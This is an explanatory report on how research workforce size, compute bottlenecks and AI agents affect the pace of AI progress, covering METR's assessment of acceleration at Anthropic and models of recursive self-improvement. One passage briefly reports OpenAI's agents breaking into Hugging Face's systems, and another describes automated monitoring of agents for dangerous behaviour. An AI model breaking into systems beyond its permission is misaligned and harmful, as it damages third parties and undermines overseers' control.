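Brooks was writing about a single project with a deadline. Managers can avoid many of those conversations by dividing up the work, as Apollo's managers did. A research field can also divide into independent projects, which need little coordination but are more likely to duplicate each other's work. If three AI companies each discover the same training method and keep it secret, the field has done the same work three times. The penalty therefore depends partly on how open and well organised the field is.

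Even well-organised research has diminishing returns, as computer chess shows. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test each proposed change in thousands of games spread across many computers. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as a measure of research effort and estimated an a of 0.39. At that value, three times as many tests make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, even though the tests need little coordination. A likely reason is that developers test their most promising ideas first, so additional tests go to weaker ones.

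### Less able recruits

A growing field may also have to hire people who are less suited to research. Suppose 1,000 researchers gain 2,000 colleagues who are each half as productive. Headcount triples but research effort doubles, so a forecaster who uses headcount will estimate a at about 0.63 (ln 2 / ln 3) even if nobody duplicates any work.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that something like this happened in the United States. Using data on the distribution of earnings and a model of how people choose between research and other work, they estimate that researchers' average ability fell substantially as research took up a larger share of the workforce.

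This makes the long-run outlook somewhat better than Bloom and colleagues' results suggest. If research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers, each unit of effort achieved more than those results imply. The fall in ability should also end once research stops taking a larger share of workers, which is why Ekerdt and Wu call this part of the decline transitory. AI is still drawing a growing share of technical workers, so the field has probably not reached that point.

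This problem may affect AI less than research as a whole. High pay and prestige can attract people more able than the field's existing staff, as happened when leading physicists joined the wartime laboratories. Newcomers to AI publish less than established authors, but much of the difference comes from inexperience. Earnings are also an imperfect measure of research ability because they rise with demand, as Goolsbee found for physicists.

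### Crowded fields

Even if every recruit is excellent, other researchers can read only so many papers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that when a field publishes many papers a year, its most-cited papers tend to stay the same. New papers are less likely to disrupt existing work and rarely become highly cited. Those that do become highly cited don't do so by gradually gaining attention.

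Chu and Evans suggest that busy readers stop judging each paper on its merits. According to Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021), readers instead compare new work with existing paradigms. Ten times as many papers could then contain many more good ideas, but readers might notice few of them.

Fields usually grow as they age, however, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of time. In their supplementary material, Chu and Evans acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out another explanation, in which a young field explores several directions, settles on a productive one and then grows because of it. The stable set of famous papers would then be a cause of growth. Also, citations measure attention, which can stay on old papers while a technology keeps improving.

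AI researchers can test many ideas cheaply, which should help good ones spread. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, calls the study's hypothesis plausible except for tools that a single laboratory can check, such as deep learning. A training trick that lowers costs will attract users even if its inventor is unknown. New theories don't have this advantage, and neither do approaches that work poorly until someone invests heavily in them. Crowding is therefore a bigger concern if AGI depends on an unfashionable idea than if it depends on many small improvements to current methods.

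### Returns to research in AI software

Software progress in AI usually means reaching the same performance with less computing power. In computer vision, the computing power needed halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year. For language models, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) assumes about a threefold improvement a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent estimate in which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or improves about 6.3-fold a year. A reasonable current range is three- to sixfold a year, though these figures measure the computing power needed for training and leave out some improvements that developers make afterwards.

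Combining such rates with the growth in researchers gives estimates of r. The figure for language models comes from Ho and Whitfill, and the rest from Erdil and colleagues. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, and linear programming is a method for finding the best plan under constraints.

| Area of software | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
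|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Stockfish chess program | 0.8 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |

Stockfish has the narrowest interval because its developers keep daily records of their tests and more than 250 measurements of the program's strength. For each of the other four areas, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, which they used to narrow a very wide initial range of possible values.

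Stockfish is also an example of how dividing growth rates can mislead. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full data. This shortcut is reliable when both quantities have grown steadily for a long time, but that is rarely true in young AI fields.

The intervals also leave out uncertainty about which researchers to count. The computer vision estimate counts authors of papers on both computer vision and deep learning. For simple division to give the estimated r, that group must have grown by about 89% a year. The number of authors in all AI categories on arXiv grew by 34% a year over a similar period, and dividing by that rate instead would more than double r, to about 3.1. Forecasters can apply an estimate of r only to the growth of the group used to calculate it. Multiplying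 an r of 3.1 by the growth of the smaller group would greatly overestimate progress.

Ho and Whitfill tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. They put continuous growth at 0.85 a year for staff and 1.3 for computing power, or about 2.3-fold and 3.7-fold. They guessed that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of research, and weighted the two inputs accordingly:

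r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The numerator, 1.1, is the threefold annual improvement in software written as a continuous rate. If we instead use the other published rate, a doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months, the numerator becomes 1.85 and r rises from just below 1 to 1.6. The estimate also leaves out research at universities and other companies, which OpenAI benefits from.

Chan and colleagues list further errors that could bias the estimates of r in either direction. Many software improvements work best in very large models. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, gives large gains at high computing power but fairly small ones at low computing power. Some progress credited to researchers' ideas may therefore come from larger computers, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out progress in how developers refine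 models after their main training, which would make them too low.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

These estimates come from years in which AI companies added both people and computers. To predict the effect of adding only people, we need to know how well they can make up for a shortage of computing power. Better researchers might design experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. But if every good idea has to pass a large and expensive test, additional researchers will mostly increase the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

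Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a company can replace much of one input with the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, however much of the other there is. At zero, neither can replace the other. The table shows how much research effort grows when a laboratory adds researchers but no computing power, assuming the two inputs matter equally at the start and leaving out the parallelisation penalty.

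| σ | 3 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.9 times the effort | 330 times | No limit |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.7 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

The value of σ makes little difference when a company triples its staff, unless σ is close to zero, but it matters enormously for a thousandfold increase, which is possible only with AI researchers. The row for σ = 0.83 matches an example in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold.

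Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They checked how computing power per employee changed as its price fell relative to pay. The companies bought so much more computing power that its share of their research costs rose, as we would expect if it can replace researchers. This gave a σ of 2.58.

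Another version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than computing became cheaper, so the cost of each experiment rose relative to researchers' pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, so they apparently couldn't use more staff instead. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

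Neither result is reliable enough to settle the question. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the version with large experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change. The version based on raw computing power has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer so much.

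The method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and computers at market prices, but AI companies have obtained computing power through investment deals and paid staff in shares whose value later rose sharply. They may also limit hiring because they can't train newcomers fast enough, which would lead the method to underestimate how useful people are.

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests of a given size. But if researchers use the same improvement to train a more capable model, and useful tests must grow in proportion, the number of tests stays the same. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments can predict what works in large models.

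The evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would keep additional researchers from speeding up progress. Researchers already use results from very small models to predict the performance of much larger ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions. But according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. Some models leave the issue out. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour, but does not consider whether a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the process.

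Ho and Whitfill also calculate a middle case with σ equal to 1. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, adding only researchers gives a third of the usual returns. Even the estimate of 1.9 for language models then falls to about 0.6. Tripling the number of researchers would raise research effort by a factor of only 1.4 (3^(1/3)), before any losses from duplication or coordination. This is a substantial gain for a company with money to spend, but much smaller than the growth in headcount.

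### How to narrow the range

The formula is less reliable the faster the workforce grows, because economists have mostly tested it on growth of a few percent a year. It also sets no limit on the speed of progress, given enough researchers, even though some experiments take weeks and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Doubling or tripling staff is much closer to past experience than suddenly adding millions of AI researchers, so the formula should be a better guide to the effects of hiring than to those of full automation.

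Ho and Whitfill believe that existing data can't reduce the uncertainty much further, so they propose experiments. A laboratory could randomly give some researchers more computing power than others and compare the improvements they find. It could also test whether methods that work in small models still work in larger ones. Testing this at the largest scale would require a training run as big as those of the leading companies, which very few organisations can afford.

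Those companies already have some of the missing information. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring them to report how they divide research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. With several years of such figures, economists could estimate the returns to research effort without guessing how much of that effort came from people.

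## AI systems doing the work of specialists

A field has to train or recruit each new human specialist, but a company can add an AI agent by starting another copy of a model it already has. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little guidance. Research effort in AI could therefore grow much faster than it has in any field in the past. By late 2026 there was good evidence that agents were speeding up work at the leading companies, but by much less than you would expect from the number of agents.

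### Copying instead of training

In the supervision model, every new specialist needs years of training and part of a supervisor's time. A developer also spends months training an AI model, but only once. After that, the number of copies it can run depends on computing power:

number of agents = computing power set aside for agents / computing power each agent uses

Suppose a laboratory can run 30,000 agents and quadruples its computing power each year, as OpenAI has recently done. If the agents' share of that power stays constant, the laboratory can run 60,000 agents after six months and 120,000 after a year. A human field would take about 1.5 years to double through conversion and 7.7 years through doctorates. An upgrade also reaches every agent at once, whereas people have to learn a new method one by one.

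Computing power is a constraint because agents compete for chips with experiments, training runs and paying customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company placed security restrictions on work with Astra, its most capable model. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for one kind of experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Their use of other models for the same kind of work rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so they evidently had other uses for the chips.

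Long tasks also require agents to be very reliable. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, it will finish a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so they do better than this on real tasks. But a small gain in reliability can still make much longer tasks possible.

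Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Two people who each independently miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%, but two copies that miss the same errors will still miss 10%. Thousands of copies may also try similar ideas, which would make the parallelisation penalty larger than it is for a varied group of people.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude, its AI system, does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

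Claude led less than 1% of the work (AL4) in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, so people and Claude collaborated (AL3) on roughly two-thirds of it. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. The models could easily misjudge who did what, for instance when people solved the hard part of a problem in a conversation that left no record.

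The index also doesn't measure speed. If 26% of the work had stopped taking any human time and nothing else had changed, the staff could have done 1.35 times as much (1 / 0.74). In practice, having to supervise that work reduces the gain, while getting help with most of the rest increases it.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results.

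OpenAI also reported that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of computing a day to run agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 a year, comparable to a professional salary. The tenth who used agents most used more than $7,000 worth a day.

### Why agents can't be counted as researchers

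Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's research workforce had in effect quadrupled in a few months.

However, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds eight times as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug in an hour.

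People also have to keep agents on course. In the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes, so this figure may exclude much of the exploratory research.

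The same problem applies to the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic had at work at any one time in August. The company's recent figures suggest that it has about 3,000 technical staff, which makes ten agents for each of them. Even if every agent were as good as a specialist, so that research effort rose 11-fold, progress would be only about 2.5 times as fast (11^0.39). This uses the exponent that Erdil and colleagues estimated for the Stockfish chess program.

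A simple rule called Amdahl's law shows how much the remaining human work matters. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speedup is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it 10 times as fast | AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
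| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If AI can do only half of the work, doing that half instantly rather than 10 times as fast makes little difference. Having AI take on the tasks that still hold people up usually helps more. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

Companies can use AI for reviewing too. Anthropic already does this to monitor its agents for dangerous behaviour. An automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated checks, according to Mint, and people look at about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000. Checking research the same way would remove much of the human bottleneck. But if the reviewing model has the same blind spots as the model that did the work, researchers could build on wrong results for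 months before anyone noticed.

### Benchmarks, code and experiments

AI systems have improved fastest on research tasks with known answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. In 2024 AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later they had nearly reached the maximum score. But a system that reproduces a paper is given the question, the method and the data, which the original researchers had to work out themselves. Public benchmarks like this one also can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

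Counts of code and experiments are closer to everyday research, but they are hard to interpret too. OpenAI reports that its researchers contributed code faster in 2026, and that experiments per active experimenter in August were at their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, and it considers the link between the amount of code and research progress uncertain. As agents take over more tasks, researchers will spend a larger share of their time on the tasks agents do badly, so code output could keep rising faster than research progress.

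### Structural biology after AlphaFold2

Within several years, AI took over a specialist task in structural biology, working out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Biologists used to need experiments that took years and cost about $100,000 per protein, and by 2020 they had solved the structures of fewer than 0.1% of known proteins. AlphaFold2 then predicted structures for more than 200 million, many of them about as accurately as experiments could. Determining that many by experiment would have cost about $20 trillion.

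Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) describes Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's study of how AlphaFold2 affected research in structural biology. The number of papers using slow experimental methods did not fall, and the best journals kept publishing them. Structural biologists combined AlphaFold2's predictions with their own experiments, because each method has weaknesses that the other can reveal.

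Research on proteins without a known structure increased considerably within a few years. One group studying zebrafish reproduction had found an important protein but lacked the expertise to work out its structure. AlphaFold2's prediction let the group design its next experiments without waiting for a specialist. The tool therefore had part of the effect of adding many structural biologists, available to any laboratory that needed one.

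Hill and Stein found no significant effect on drug development so far. Protein structure is only one of many things drug developers need to know, and Hill argues that automating any single task would not meaningfully change the rate of drug discovery. But the study covers only the first few years, and new drugs often take more than a decade to develop.

AI research may respond faster because it takes place mostly on computers and has no equivalent of a long clinical trial. A company can also move general-purpose agents to the next bottleneck once they have removed the first, whereas AlphaFold2 does only one job.

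### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI has accelerated AI research comes from an unusually detailed investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

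METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times.

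Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR added newer, unreleased Anthropic models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that ability jumped once and then improved at the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

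The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The index may also exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. And the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

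### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Hiring does not seem to explain it either, since Anthropic's workforce has grown slightly more slowly since 2024 than it did during that year. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

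METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If this means 80% of the additional speed, AI raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7 and other causes added the remaining 0.2. METR considers the figure very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

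The staff's own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. For a 12-fold gain on a fixed set of tasks, AI would have to remove about 92% of the working time (1 − 1/12).

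METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a gain for one employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised another survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much time the tools save them.

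All these findings describe people working with AI. METR's interviews suggest that Anthropic's research advances mainly through AI assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. The agents therefore multiply a research effort that still includes experienced researchers, and a company can't yet replace them by buying more chips.

### The feedback loop

When AI systems improve AI research, the next systems can improve it further. People often call this recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the process and ask when it would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on the product of three numbers:

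loop strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

Each number is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. Suppose 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1.5% more efficient, 1% more efficient algorithms make models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable models add 0.5% to research effort. The loop strength is then 0.6 (1.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). An initial 1% gain in efficiency leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%.

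If the loop strength is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the last, and progress keeps accelerating. The rounds shrink when the strength is below 1, and a given growth rate of human research effort produces, in the long run, 1 / (1 − loop strength) times as much progress as it would without feedback. That multiple is 2 at a strength of 0.5, 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop was still below the threshold. They calculate that reaching it would require each one-point improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From the gains that AI engineers reported, they estimate that each point had added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would rise 2.4-fold at 9% and fourfold at 15%.

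Dividing 9% by 15% gives a loop strength of about 0.6. If it stayed constant, hiring would eventually produce 2.5 times as much progress as it would without feedback. A loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore produce the twofold acceleration that METR estimates. Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing during the period, so the acceleration doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

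The estimate is rough because it relies on the kind of self-reports that METR distrusts. If engineers exaggerate their gains, the true figure is below 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the effect has been growing, so an average over the whole period may be too low for the newest models. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on running AI models for research, since no public data on this exist.

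### Why the loop could weaken

Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In the model, this does not happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if progress is limited by computing power, data or some task that AI does badly.

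AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and agents can improve only the second. If they make it ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Further improvements to the second process can't raise that figure above two. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It is most likely where results are easy to check, such as in making existing models run faster, but there may be little room for improvement in those areas. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed.

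AI systems could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at medicine, management or other work that is hard to check. Such narrow progress would still speed up AI research, but it would bring AGI closer only if the faster research led to broader abilities. We can't tell from METR's estimate whether progress is narrow or broad, because its index covers mostly well-specified tasks.

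Revenue could also strengthen the loop, because companies earn more from more capable models and can spend the money on chips and data. This has already happened at individual companies, but it is slower than improving software because companies first have to build data centres.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

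### Whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold

Anthropic formally defines dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans for increasingly capable models. Cotra (2026) summarises the definition's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research.

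In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, believes Anthropic has already passed it.

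These positions are closer than they sound. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether progress is just below or just above twice the old rate. The ratio also depends on the comparison period. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and if progress was faster in an earlier period, the ratio under Anthropic's definition would be lower. Anthropic's policy also refers to overall ability, which is harder to measure than performance on well-specified tasks.

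Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He also promised a separate analysis by Anthropic in the following weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

Company leaders disagree more about how to respond. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies could manage the pace safely themselves, according to *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its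 research and development* (Ghaffary).

AI companies' decisions could affect timelines as much as technical limits do. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its security. If companies pause more often as agents become more capable, progress will be slower than the available research effort would allow.

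## What researchers and forecasters expect

Most AGI forecasts don't separate the effect of hiring researchers from other causes of progress. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016, has asked about that effect directly.

### How much progress half the researchers would have made

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey round, with 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading conferences and journals. For one question, respondents estimated how much AI progress would have been lost if only half as much of an input had been available over the past decade. The five inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on larger and more available datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

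On average, respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most. They thought halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least, though they considered all five inputs substantial. Grace and colleagues argue that this fairly even spread is evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* uses data on inputs and outputs and reaches the opposite conclusion.

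The survey did not cut every input by the same amount, which makes the ranking hard to interpret. For computing, respondents imagined costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale. If computing had become 100 times cheaper over the decade, for example, they imagined it becoming only 10 times cheaper. A dollar would then buy a tenth as much computing, while the number of researchers was cut only by half. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for researchers and researchers produce the algorithms.

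Published estimates of the exponent *a* imply that halving research effort initially slows progress by 1 − 2^(−a), or between 7% and 45%. Many respondents instead answered 0% or 100%. An answer of 100% means that half as many researchers would have achieved nothing in ten years, so Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), asked about the opposite case, in which computing power is unlimited. It found that 51.2% of experts thought this would at least double the rate of progress. Nearly half therefore expected a smaller gain or none, perhaps because they thought a shortage of people or ideas would hold the field back. The survey predates the success of large language models, so many of the experts might answer differently now.

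AI Impacts published another survey round in September 2026. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes questions about dates, the speed of progress and its consequences, but gives no new results for the five inputs.

### How the expected dates have moved

AI Impacts asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows when the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance of each milestone.

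| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The latest answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. About 10% of the people invited replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

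Past forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress in at least one area, mathematics. In 2023, survey respondents expected AI to take 22 years to reach an even chance of proving theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal, and 27 years for solving long-standing problems. By September 2026, AI systems had solved six of the 50 unsolved research problems that Epoch AI tracks, and OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, according to 80,000 Hours. Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well because answers are easy to check, so forecasts for other work may not be as far off.

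Respondents' views have changed much less on what would happen after machines could do every task. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 299 people about the argument that AI systems doing research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument was probably right, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it was probably wrong. The median answer was about an even chance, as it was in 2016 and 2022.

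### Researchers on automating their own work

In a newer but much smaller online survey, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 when AI would be able to improve itself with little human help. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% thought AI could already do this and 21.4% expected it within two years. Another 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% thought it would never happen.

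With 103 people, sampling error could move the 26.2% by about eight percentage points in either direction. The question was also so broad that people who agree about the facts could answer it differently. For example, an AI system that writes most of a company's code already helps to build its successor, but people still choose what to build.

In the same survey, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough. If the majority is right, the supply of specialists matters more than it would if scaling were enough.

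Researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a 2026 figure from Anthropic of roughly 4 times. Anthropic staff later reported a 12-fold gain. Interviews can show which tasks account for such gains, but METR's fifteen or so interviews were all at one company that uses AI unusually heavily.

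### Todd's argument about 2030

Benjamin Todd makes the most direct connection between the number of researchers and the date of AGI. In his article for 80,000 Hours, which he updated in October 2026, the argument runs:

1. AI progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms.
2. Computing power has grown quickly because companies keep spending more on it.
3. Each improvement in algorithms makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress needs an exponentially growing research workforce.
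4. Neither kind of growth can continue at its current rate much beyond 2030.
5. So either AI becomes able to sustain its own progress by about then, or progress slows significantly.

Todd notes that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled in size. The number of machine learning papers doubled roughly every two years. He acknowledges that it is hard to tell who is advancing AI's abilities and who is selling products or doing other research. If the number of people advancing AI's abilities has to double every one to three years, he expects the supply of talent to start limiting growth in the early 2030s.

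This range leaves the date very uncertain. Suppose the relevant workforce is the 20,900 researchers and engineers that Zeki Data counted at ten AI companies, and that it can grow to at most about 309,000, the number of people who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2025. It would reach that limit after 3.9 doublings, around 2030 if it doubled every year and about 2038 if it doubled every three years. At the 23% annual growth in hiring that Zeki measured, it would take 13 years.

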